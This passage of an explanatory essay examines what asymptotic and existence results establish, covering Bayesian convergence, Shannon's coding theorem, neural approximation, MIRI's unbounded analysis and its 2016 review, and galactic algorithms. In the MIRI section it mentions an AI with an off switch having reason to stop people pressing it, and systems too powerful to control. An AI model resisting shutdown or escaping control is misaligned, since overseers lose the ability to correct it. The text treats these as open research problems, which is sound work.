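Lin also gives a version for Bayesians, who start with a probability for every hypothesis (a *prior*) and revise it by the rules of probability as data arrive. This version requires the probability that all ravens are black to tend to 1 if only black ravens are ever observed. But no observation can favour this hypothesis over the hypothesis that a white raven exists and is never observed. Bayesians can meet the requirement only by giving the second hypothesis a prior of zero, which demands a great deal of confidence before any evidence.

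### When Bayesians come to agree

Many Bayesians allow people to start from different priors, and point to convergence theorems when critics call this too subjective. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known one in 1962. If two people see the same data and their priors agree on which events have probability zero, both must be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that their largest disagreement about any future event tends to zero.

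The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can take arbitrarily long. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 70% of the time. Alice thinks both equally likely, while Bob gives the 70% hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They agree on what is possible, so the theorem applies. Seventy heads in 100 tosses multiply the odds in favour of 70% by about 3,700, which makes Alice nearly certain of 70% but leaves Bob nearly certain of 50%. If the share of heads stays at 70%, the odds rise tenfold every 28 tosses, and Bob will think the two hypotheses equally likely after about 2,800 tosses. If he had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, he would need about 28 million.

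The condition on the priors is also stricter than it looks, because it covers events that only an infinite sequence could settle. Suppose Carol is sure that the coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time, and Dan spreads his probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. Dan then gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 70% heads, to which Carol gives probability one. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, even though Dan's forecast for the next toss will approach Carol's if she is right.

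Convergence to the truth has a similar condition. A Bayesian who starts out certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time will never learn otherwise. What a theorem about convergence "with probability 1" shows therefore depends on whose probability it uses. If it uses the learner's own prior, the theorem shows that the learner expects to succeed, but actual success depends on whether the prior was any good.

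### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty of success counts against Bayesianism. In his example, an agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it belongs to some class, such as the sequences whose digits are all the same from some point on. No finite number of digits can settle whether it does.

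Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever she has seen, some continuation would bring her probability for "eventually constant" to at least 50% and another would bring it below 50%. She never settles on an answer if the sequence keeps alternating between digits that bring her to 50% or more and digits that bring her below. Belot proves that sequences on which she never settles are typical in a topological sense, because the remaining sequences form a countable union of sets that are negligible by Lin's definition. Yet her own prior gives a total probability of zero to the sequences on which she fails.

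Belot points out that any method faces the same difficulty with this problem. He objects that a Bayesian is not allowed to admit even a small chance of failing. He rejects the reply that the sequences on which she fails are sceptical fantasies. His reason is that the data would eventually refute every false hypothesis about which sequence she is seeing.

The topological result is weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. In the same sense of "typical", a typical sequence of coin tosses has no limiting frequency of heads, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. Few people would conclude that they should expect the share of heads never to settle. But Belot's complaint requires only that a reasonable person may have some doubt about her own success.

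In *Bayesian humility* (2015), Elga replies that Bayesians can allow such doubt if they drop countable additivity. This rule requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens to equal the sum of their probabilities. It rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each ticket has probability zero but some ticket must win. The convergence theorems rely on the rule, so an agent who rejects it need not be certain that she will converge. Gong and colleagues object in *Deceptive Credences* (2020) that the modest beliefs Elga proposes can converge to certainty in a falsehood, which they do not consider modest. Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that modesty instead requires imprecise probabilities.

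If Belot is right, proving that a Bayesian expects to converge to the truth gives little support to her present beliefs, because she would expect to converge even on problems where she would fail. Elga's reply means she need not be certain that she will converge, but it gives no other reason to trust what she believes now.

### What a limit property can rule out

Huber grants that convergence alone may not make a series of guesses worth having, but thinks a series that does not converge to the truth is clearly undesirable. Strictly speaking, though, convergence is too strong even as a minimum requirement. A rule that gives the same estimates as the straight rule for the first 10¹⁰⁰ tosses, and 50% for ever after, does not converge to 70%, but nobody would ever be worse off for using it. So whether a rule converges does not by itself show whether its guess after 100 tosses is justified.

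Failure to converge is still a bad sign in a method without an artificial switch of this kind, because the fault is often present in small samples too. The estimate of a scale's variance from two readings per object, for instance, is on average half the true value with ten objects, just as it is in the limit. A telephone survey that misses poorer households misses them with 500 respondents as well as with 50,000. For methods like these, convergence is a reasonable minimum requirement, and a failure to converge is a reason to look for an error in the current estimate.

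A theorem about long-run convergence can support a present guess only if it also restricts the early stages of inquiry. A cap on retractions, Lin's stability and a finite bound on regret all do this.

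## What an existence proof establishes

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg listed three properties that a method for sorting points into clusters should have. Changing the unit of distance should not change the clusters. Every possible grouping should be the answer for some set of distances. And if the points within each cluster move closer together while the clusters move apart, the method should still return the same clusters. For three or more points there are methods with any two of these properties, but Kleinberg proved that no method has all three, however much computing power it uses.

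An existence proof shows that some object has all the desired properties. Those properties are therefore consistent with one another, and no impossibility theorem can rule out the combination. Later researchers can then look for a simpler or faster object with the same properties. They may still fail, because speed is an additional requirement, and the proof does not show that any fast object has the other properties.

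How much an existence proof tells us depends on whether anyone had reason to doubt the conclusion and on how much the requirements rule out. A proof that some program plays perfect noughts and crosses would surprise nobody. Newton's method and a search through the fractions both converge to √2, so a proof that some convergent method exists would be no evidence that a good one does.

It can be reasonable to doubt that one algorithm can have two properties even when each is easy to achieve alone. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Nate Soares then directed, had two algorithms for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. One respected logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never totaled more than 100%. The other picked up statistical patterns, such as those in the digits of π. In *Comments on the Open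 Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) considered neither very interesting in its own right. He was surprised that the simple ways of getting the two properties did not combine, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

### Shannon's channel coding theorem

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, published one of the most fruitful existence proofs in 1948. Suppose a channel transmits bits and flips each one independently with probability 11%. If the sender repeats every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error per bit falls to 3.4%. With five repetitions it falls to 1.1%. But repetition also lowers the *code rate*, the number of message bits per transmitted bit, to 1/3 in the first case and 1/5 in the second. Repetition can push the error toward zero only if the code rate goes to zero too, and before Shannon, engineers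 generally expected every scheme to have this drawback.

Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a *capacity*, and that at any code rate below it there are codes whose probability of error tends to zero as the blocks of transmitted bits get longer. No such codes exist at rates above capacity. If the channel flips a share p of the bits, the capacity is 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.11 the capacity is about 0.50, so a sender who roughly doubles the length of a message can make the probability of error as small as they like, provided the blocks are long enough.

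The proof uses random codes. For blocks of n bits and a code rate R, choose 2^(nR) codewords, each by tossing a fair coin n times. The received word will differ from the codeword sent in about 0.11n places. About 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ possible words are that close to the received word, so any other codeword is among them with probability about 2^(−n/2). With 2^(nR) codewords, the chance that the receiver confuses the right one with another is at most about 2^(−n(1/2 − R)). As n grows, this tends to zero if R is below 1/2, and so does the chance that the channel flips many more bits than usual. These probabilities are averages over all random codes, and at least one code must be as good as the average.

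Most of the codes are nearly as good, since at most a tenth of them can have more than ten times the average error. A good code is therefore easy to find but hard to use. With n = 1,000 and a code rate of 0.4, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Because a random list has no structure, the receiver has no practical way to find the codeword closest to what it received.

Shannon's theorem meets both conditions for an informative existence proof, because engineers had doubted the conclusion and the desiderata exclude repetition, the obvious bad solution. The theorem also gave later researchers a number to measure any code against.

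### From random codes to practical ones

Robert Gallager proposed *low-density parity-check codes* in his 1960 doctoral thesis. Each codeword has to pass many checks, each of which requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver passes estimates back and forth between the bits and the checks, and each round takes work proportional to the block length. That was still too much for the computers of the time, and most researchers forgot these codes until David MacKay, Radford Neal and others revived them in the mid-1990s.

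By then Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima had presented *turbo codes*, in 1993. A turbo encoder encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in scrambled order, and two decoders exchange estimates until they agree. At an error rate of one bit in 100,000, their code needed only about 17% more signal power than the minimum allowed by Shannon's limit. They had found the design largely by experiment and had no proof that it would come so close. In 2001 a low-density code with blocks of ten million bits came within 1% of the minimum power in simulations.

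In 2009 Erdal Arıkan supplied a proof for a practical design, *polar codes*. The design is easiest to follow for a channel that erases half of the bits. It combines two uses of the channel into two artificial channels, one that loses 75% of its bits and one that loses 25%. Repeating the step gives four channels, which lose about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many repetitions almost all the channels are nearly useless or nearly perfect, and the sender puts the message on the nearly perfect ones, which make up half of the total. Encoding and decoding take about n log n steps for a block of n bits. But this guarantee is also asymptotic, and at moderate lengths polar codes did worse than the best low-density and turbo codes until Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy improved the decoder in 2011. The 5G mobile standard uses low-density codes for data and polar codes for control signals.

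Shannon's proof came 45 years before the first codes that approached his limit in practice. It encouraged people to keep looking for such codes, although it didn't show how to design them, and the scrambling in a turbo code imitates the randomness in the proof. Knowing the capacity helped even more, because anyone could simulate a new code, count its errors and see how far it was from the limit.

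Other existence proofs of this type have had less success in leading to explicit constructions. Paul Erdős showed in 1947, with a similar random argument, that 1,024 people can be acquainted so that no 20 all know one another and no 20 are all strangers. The same holds for groups of k among 2^(k/2) people. A random pattern of acquaintances almost always works, but as of 2023 nobody had found an explicit construction that provably does as well at every size.

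### How long the blocks must be

Shannon's theorem leaves open how long a block must be. Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú answered this in 2010 with bounds for finite lengths and a simple approximation to them. For a channel that flips bits, the best achievable code rate is about

C − √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε) + log₂(n)/(2n).

Here C is the capacity and ε is the probability of decoding a block wrongly. Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε, which is 3.09 for ε = 0.001. V, the *dispersion*, measures how much the noise varies. It equals p(1 − p) times the square of log₂((1 − p)/p), or about 0.89 for p = 0.11.

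| Block length in bits | Code rate with one block in 1,000 wrong | Code rate with one block in a million wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.491 | 0.486 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.497 | 0.496 |

The loss at short lengths comes from random variation in the noise. In a block of 1,000 bits, the channel flips 110 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. A code that may fail only once in a thousand blocks must correct about 141 flips, and a channel that always flipped 14.1% of its bits would have a capacity of 0.41. In an equally unlucky block of 10,000 bits, the channel flips only about 12%.

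So the limit is a good guide for this channel at lengths that engineers use. Even at 1,000 bits, the best codes are far more efficient than repetition. One block of that length can carry a message of about 410 bits, whereas a sender who repeated every bit would need 23 copies of each, or 9,430 bits in all, for the same reliability. However, the formula describes the best code of each length regardless of how much computation decoding takes, and, like a limit theorem, it need not show how to construct that code.

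### Neural networks that can approximate anything

A neural network with one hidden layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs, passes each through a simple curve, and takes a weighted sum of the results. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the *universal approximation theorem*. For every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some network of this kind stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

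There had been some reason for doubt, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks without a hidden layer cannot represent some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. The theorem showed that a single hidden layer removes this limitation.

Still, being able to approximate every continuous function is a weak requirement. Polynomials meet it, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, and so do lookup tables. For a function of one input between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, a table with 100 equal cells is accurate to 0.005. With ten inputs, a table with cells of the same width would need 10²⁰ of them. The corresponding theorem about networks does not explain why they recognise faces well, since lookup tables have the same guarantee and would be impractical for that task.

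The theorem is also pointwise in the function, because no fixed network size is enough for every function. Suppose each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, as in many modern networks. With one input and m such units, the output consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces. A wave with 1,000 cycles changes sign at least 1,999 times between its peaks and troughs, and a straight piece can change sign only once. Even a rough approximation that only matches the wave's sign at each peak and trough therefore needs at least 1,998 units.

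The existence of good weights also doesn't mean that training will find them. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of only three simple threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so an algorithm that did it quickly in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In practice, developers train much larger networks by adjusting the weights step by step to reduce the errors on the training examples, and this works remarkably well. They had to learn that from experiments, because the theorem that good weights exist would be true even if training always failed.

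### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power first

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. He argued, correctly, that a human player was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because a calculating machine follows a determined sequence of steps, while a chess position doesn't determine the opponent's next move.

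Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess contains the idea that Poe lacked. A program can follow every legal move and reply to the end of the game, label the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards, assuming both players always choose their best move. Such a program plays perfect chess without knowing in advance what the opponent will do. Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10¹²⁰, so he also described programs that look only a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by features such as the number of pieces. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a much improved program of this kind, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

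No real computer could examine all those games. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, suggests that a clever civilisation might get about 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of our universe. But Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the step from Poe to the exhaustive program was real progress. He calls the method *unbounded analysis*. Researchers ask what program they would write with unlimited computing power, and if they cannot answer, they conclude that they do not yet understand the problem. Nobody can write such a program for an AI system that reliably does what its designers want, so he recommends working on that first. Soares describes MIRI's approach in similar terms. Its researchers imagined designing a safe system for a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for obstacles they could not overcome even in principle.

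The argument starts from the claim that a problem nobody can solve with unlimited computing power is also unsolvable with less. This is correct if only the solver gets the extra power, because a program for a small computer also runs on a large one. It can fail if an opponent gets the extra power too. For example, public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange secrets over an open line because an eavesdropper would need far too long to work out the private key. If everyone had unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper could try every key, and the method would be useless. The claim can also fail in AI safety, wherever the system that people want to control would have unlimited computing power as well.

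Even where the claim holds, researchers need not solve the unlimited version first. A practical solution is also a solution for an unlimited computer, so they may go straight for the practical one. Around 2000, nobody could have written a definition of a cat in terms of pixels, for a computer of any size. Engineers got around this by training networks on labelled photographs. Those networks grew out of decades of work on practical learning methods. A defender of unbounded analysis can reply that Solomonoff's predictor was already an ideal way to learn from examples, but the networks' designers did not derive them from it. Which order is faster is an empirical question, and the history of technology has examples of both.

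Unlimited computing power may also remove the difficulty that made the problem interesting. MIRI wanted to know how an AI system could trust a successor it designed. If the system can simulate the successor exactly, the question becomes trivial, but then the successor has to be smaller than the system that built it, which defeats the purpose. Yudkowsky suggests stating what the easy solution left out and adding it as a new requirement. Here, the system must approve its successor without predicting its every action. This is sensible, but the quality of the exercise then depends on somebody noticing what is missing, while engineers who run their programs learn some of that from the failures.

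### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with the help of four technical advisers and eight academics. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion "particularly tentative". The advisers estimated that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced the reviewed work in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years.

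Several comments in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) concern asymptotic guarantees. One academic pointed out that the algorithm respecting logical relations takes double-exponential time, meaning a number of steps like 2^(2ⁿ), or about 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. The reviewer also suspected that no algorithm could tell how close an early probability is to the final one.

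Another reviewer doubted that the desiderata had much to do with safety, because they allow a system to treat an unproved claim as certain until further computation corrects it. A weaker system that misses many patterns but has well-calibrated confidence might be safer. This reviewer also thought such guarantees were easy to obtain for real systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, would play perfectly if its search were infinitely large, but we learn little about the actual program from that. If the reviewer is right, the desiderata fail the condition that they should exclude bad solutions.

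The sharpest objection came from a reviewer of the paper on learning patterns from computations whose results arrive late. The reviewer found ideal methods with infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computing power "rather intriguing if not self-defeating", since the question arises only because computing power is scarce, and a reasoner with unlimited power could run the computations instead of forecasting their results.

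MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable. In his detailed reply, Soares granted that neither of the two papers on mathematical probabilities was compelling on its own. He was not looking for practical algorithms, and he read "doubly exponential" mainly as "computable", which was progress because earlier ideals of induction were uncomputable. This answers the complaint about running time, if the aim is an existence proof. It also partly answers the charge of self-defeat, because a reasoner given an enormous amount of time can still face questions about computations that it lacks the time to run. But an existence proof cannot settle whether the desiderata were the right ones, which one reviewer doubted.

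Soares traced the disagreement to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of system people build first. He compared the theory he wanted to classical probability theory, which helps engineers analyse algorithms for handling uncertainty about the world.

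In comments that Soares appended to his reply, Yudkowsky put most of the value at a stage before the existence proof. An AI system with an off switch may have a reason to stop people from pressing it, or to make them press it. Yudkowsky thought the first gain comes when people stop joking about this and recognise it as an open problem. A solution for unlimited computing power comes next, and one that works with real machine learning comes much later. Stuart Armstrong had proposed making the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because people now knew what a better one would have to fix. On this account, stating the problem precisely can be worth more than the existence proof that follows.

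Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $3 million over two years. It wanted to encourage a greater variety of approaches and was unsure of its own assessment. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years.

Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained his remaining doubts in 2017. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced systems if they did little other safety research, and about 10% once he took other research into account. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The best candidates were Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. Two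 accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker argument. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He still wanted some of MIRI's work to continue, because few others would do it and a 10% chance of being very useful was worth some money.

Shannon's theorem is the natural counterexample to Dewey's scepticism about ideal theories, but coding theorists could measure how far any code was from capacity. Nobody at MIRI or elsewhere has a comparable measure of how far a real AI system is from an ideal reasoner, or of whether closing the gap would make it safer. Soares acknowledged that choosing which puzzles to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, and that such intuitions are very hard to convey.

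### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Deep learning has since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought possible. By 2023 Yudkowsky was saying that too little time remained for MIRI's mathematical research to make a large difference. As of March 2026, the first papers listed for 2024 and 2025 on MIRI's publication list are about the computing power behind new algorithms, the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI work, governance and the limits of safety evaluations. A shortage of time is a reason to put aside any slow research, so this change of direction is evidence about how much time MIRI thinks is left rather than evidence that the theorems were worthless.

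Critics now object that the theory would look the same whatever kind of AI system people had built, and that mathematicians who never compare their models with real systems cannot tell a good model from an elegant but wrong one. Defenders reply that people need to know what counts as a goal or a deception before they can find out whether a trained network has goals or is deceiving its users. They add that methods that work on today's systems may not carry over to much more capable ones, and that the mathematicians involved might not be as useful in a machine-learning laboratory.

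How strong these replies are depends on what the theory is for. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent design") separates several possible aims, from clearer concepts to a precise theory from which people could build a system. Researchers who want clearer concepts can try the definitions on existing networks and discard any that don't help. If the aim is a theory to build from, an existence proof that assumes unlimited computing power is only the start, and the practical version may take decades, as it did for Shannon's coding theorem (45 years) and his chess program (47 years).

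## How constants and exponents decide whether an algorithm is usable

Shannon's exhaustive chess program runs in constant time in the notation of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A chessboard allows only finitely many positions, so some fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. That is far more steps than any computer could carry out, but the notation leaves out fixed numbers, however large.

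### Big-O notation and lookup tables

Let f(n) be the largest number of steps that an algorithm takes on any input of n symbols. Then f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants C and N such that f(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every n ≥ N. For example, 3n² + 500n is O(n²), because it is at most 4n² once n reaches 500. The definition allows C and N to be arbitrarily large.

Theorists have good reason to ignore the constant C, since it depends on the machine and on what counts as a step. A computer twice as fast halves C for every algorithm but doesn't change the exponents. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it takes O(nᵏ) steps for some fixed k. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible", including in theorems about debate as a way of supervising AI systems.

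Any yes-or-no problem on inputs of exactly n bits can be solved by a program that contains a table of the answers to all 2ⁿ possible inputs and looks up the one it needs. Every such problem is therefore easy at a fixed size, so calling a problem hard is meaningful only if n grows or the size of the table counts against the program.

Some theorists do count size, by asking how many gates a *circuit* needs. Each gate performs one logical operation on two bits, and each circuit handles inputs of one length. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1974 that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to decide the truth of all sentences of up to 610 symbols in a certain simple logical language. This finite bound also rules out the lookup table.

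Such results are rare, and for half a century the best proven lower bounds on general circuits for most natural problems were small multiples of the input length. A preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026 includes, as a step in a longer proof, the claim that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported in December that independent specialists still had to verify it. Even if the claim is correct, a bound of this form rules out no circuits at a given input length until somebody works out the constants.

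### Finding the crossover

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but with 18 additions instead of four. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works on large matrices split into four blocks, and it can be repeated on the blocks until only single numbers remain. If n is a power of two, this takes 7n^(log₂ 7) − 6n² operations in total, where log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807.

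Dropping the smaller terms and setting 7n^(2.807) equal to 2n³ gives a crossover at n = 3.5^(1/0.193), or about 670. By exact count, Strassen's method takes more operations than the schoolbook method at 512 rows (281 million versus 268 million) but fewer at 1,024 rows (1.97 billion versus 2.15 billion).

When p is larger than q, a method that takes B·n^q steps takes fewer steps than one that takes A·n^p once n exceeds (B/A)^(1/(p − q)). If the exponents are close, the power 1/(p − q) is large, so the crossover comes at a very large n even when B is only modestly larger than A.

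A programmer would not use either method in its pure form. Applying Strassen's trick once and then multiplying the blocks in the ordinary way already saves operations on matrices with 16 rows. But counting operations leaves out the time a computer spends moving numbers around, and one step saves at most an eighth of the multiplications. According to the forum thread *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, people with very large matrices sometimes use a step or two, but common software libraries leave the method out because it needs extra storage, helps less with long thin matrices and has weaker guarantees against rounding error.

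### Algorithms that win only on impossible inputs

Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term *galactic algorithm* for a method that has the best known asymptotic running time but that nobody will ever use on data found on Earth.

The standard example is multiplying whole numbers. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a method that takes O(n log n log log n) steps for n-bit numbers. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) calls it a workhorse of the GNU Multiple Precision library, which programmers use for very large numbers. Schönhage and Strassen also conjectured that n log n was possible, and Harvey and van der Hoeven proved it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

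Ignoring constants, the new method is faster than the old one by a factor of log log n. With logarithms to base 2, that factor is 5.3 for numbers of a trillion bits. If the new method's constant is ten times the old one's, the new method is faster only when log log n exceeds 10, for numbers of more than 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) bits.

Henry (2025) gives a much larger threshold, 2 to the power 1729¹² bits, as the size at which the new algorithm becomes worthwhile. This threshold comes from the proof, which uses the new construction above that length and allows any other method below it. It was chosen to make the argument convenient and was not measured, so the true crossover could be far lower. Harvey and van der Hoeven have said they hope refinements will make the method practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits. By the calculation above, they would need to reduce its constant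 to within about five times that of the older method.

Theorists write ω for the smallest running-time exponent that matrix multiplication algorithms can approach. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed in 1990 that ω is below 2.3755, and more than three decades of further work lowered that bound only in the third decimal place (Li, 2026, *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*). Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. If the constant of the newer method were just 1% larger, the method would be faster only on matrices with more than about 5 × 10²⁶ rows.

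According to Li, OpenAI first improved this bound slightly by further refining the same method. It then released a proof, written by an internal AI model, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof shows that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it doesn't construct any. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". By the end of October, Pass (2026) had an explicit algorithm, described in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. It uses a scheme that recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications. When applied in enough variables and enough rounds, the scheme can approach an exponent of about 2.37 with c = 10 and about 2.26 with c = 100. Pass calls the result "galactic" because the constants are enormous, but gives no figure for them, so the table shows the crossover for two invented ratios.

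| Older and newer exponent | Rows needed if the newer constant is 10 times larger | Rows needed if it is a million times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2.807 (Strassen) | 155,000 | 10³¹ |
| 2.807 and 2.25 | 62 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2.371177 and 2.25 | 180 million | 3 × 10⁴⁹ |
| 2.371339 and 2.371177 | about 10⁶¹⁷³ | about 10³⁷⁰³⁷ |

The second row shows why one large drop in the exponent is more useful than a long series of small ones. A method with exponent 2.25 and a constant ten times Strassen's would be useful almost everywhere. If the constant were a million times Strassen's, the method would be faster only for matrices larger than about 27 billion terabytes each.

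In November OpenAI claimed a matching lower bound, that multiplying n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. This would be a finite bound, which passes n², the number of entries in the answer, at n = 16. For n = 1,000 it would require 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, while the schoolbook method uses a billion multiplications. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the computer-checked version of the proof covers only circuits without division, and that no independent review had been announced. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, also mentions a claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim.

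Researchers trying to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication don't expect their work to make graphics cards faster. Renfei Zhou, who worked on several of the records, said in Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) that the aim was to see how close to 2 the exponent can come and "whether it can be achieved in theory". An algorithm can serve that aim however large its constants are.

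### Search over all programs

In 1973, Leonid Levin described an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, on every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks every candidate solution the programs output. If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, the search finishes in about 2^ℓ·t steps. Since 2^ℓ is a constant for any one program, the search matches even the best program in big-O terms.

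Suppose the task is to split a 600-bit number into two prime factors of 300 bits, and that a good factoring program is 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, long. The constant is then 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. The search would in fact finish sooner, because it would first reach a program that only prints one particular 300-bit number, which happens to be a factor. Such a program might be 320 bits long, so the search would reach it after about 2³²⁰ steps, which is slower than trying every 300-bit number. The factoring program would speed up the search only once the factors were roughly 8,000 bits long, and the search would then take 10²⁴⁰⁸ times as long as the program itself.

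Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, a question known as P versus NP. If the answer is yes, Levin's search already solves all these problems in polynomial time, even though it has been known since 1973 and has had no practical use.

Marcus Hutter removed the multiplicative constant in 2002. His *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also drops the requirement that solutions be easy to check. The algorithm starts from any program that defines the problem, however slow, and works through all formal proofs in order. It looks for proofs that some other program computes the same function within a stated time, and meanwhile runs whichever program has the best time bound so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total running time on an input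 x as proportional to

5·t(x) + d·time_t(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time bound of any such program, time_t(x) is the time it takes to calculate that bound, and d and c depend on the program but not on x.

On long inputs, the algorithm is only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct and fast. The difficulty lies in the constants d and c. The constant c covers the search for the right proof and grows exponentially with the proof's length. If the proof takes 8,000 bits, c is at least about 10²⁴⁰⁸. For a program that needs n² steps, the factor of five then describes the running time only for inputs longer than about 10¹²⁰⁰ symbols. The constants also have no upper limit across problems, so a single choice of d and c covers every input to one problem but not every problem.

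### Whether a high exponent is an encouraging sign

Theorists often treat a polynomial-time algorithm with a large exponent as a sign that a practical one will follow, and Alex Mennen has defended logical induction by comparing it to such algorithms. The usual argument is that proving the first polynomial bound takes insight into the problem's structure, which later researchers can exploit. Historically, practical algorithms have followed in some cases but not in others.

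In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first algorithm that provably decides in polynomial time whether a number is prime, without random choices or unproved assumptions. This AKS test took about n¹² steps for an n-bit number. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later designed a version that takes about n⁶. Ignoring constants, their version reduces the work for a 1,024-bit number from 10³⁶ steps to 10¹⁸, which would still take 37 years on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

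People who need primes use the Miller–Rabin test, a randomized test from 1980. A composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes forty rounds with probability below 10⁻²⁴, and forty rounds take a fraction of a second. This bound is explicit and holds for every composite number. People who want certainty use a method based on elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that this method is fast on every input, but it has worked on numbers with tens of thousands of digits, and it produces a certificate that others can check quickly.

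Even the label "polynomial" is a poor guide to whether an algorithm is usable. A deterministic test from 1983 takes about n^(k·ln ln n) steps for some constant k, which is not polynomial because the exponent grows with n, though very slowly. If k is 1, the exponent is 1.9 for n = 1,024, and it reaches 6 only when n is about 10¹⁷⁵ and 12 when n is about 10⁷⁰⁶⁸³. The exponent of AKS did fall by half, from 12 to 6, as an optimist would have predicted, but the practical tests don't draw on AKS, and most of them predate it.

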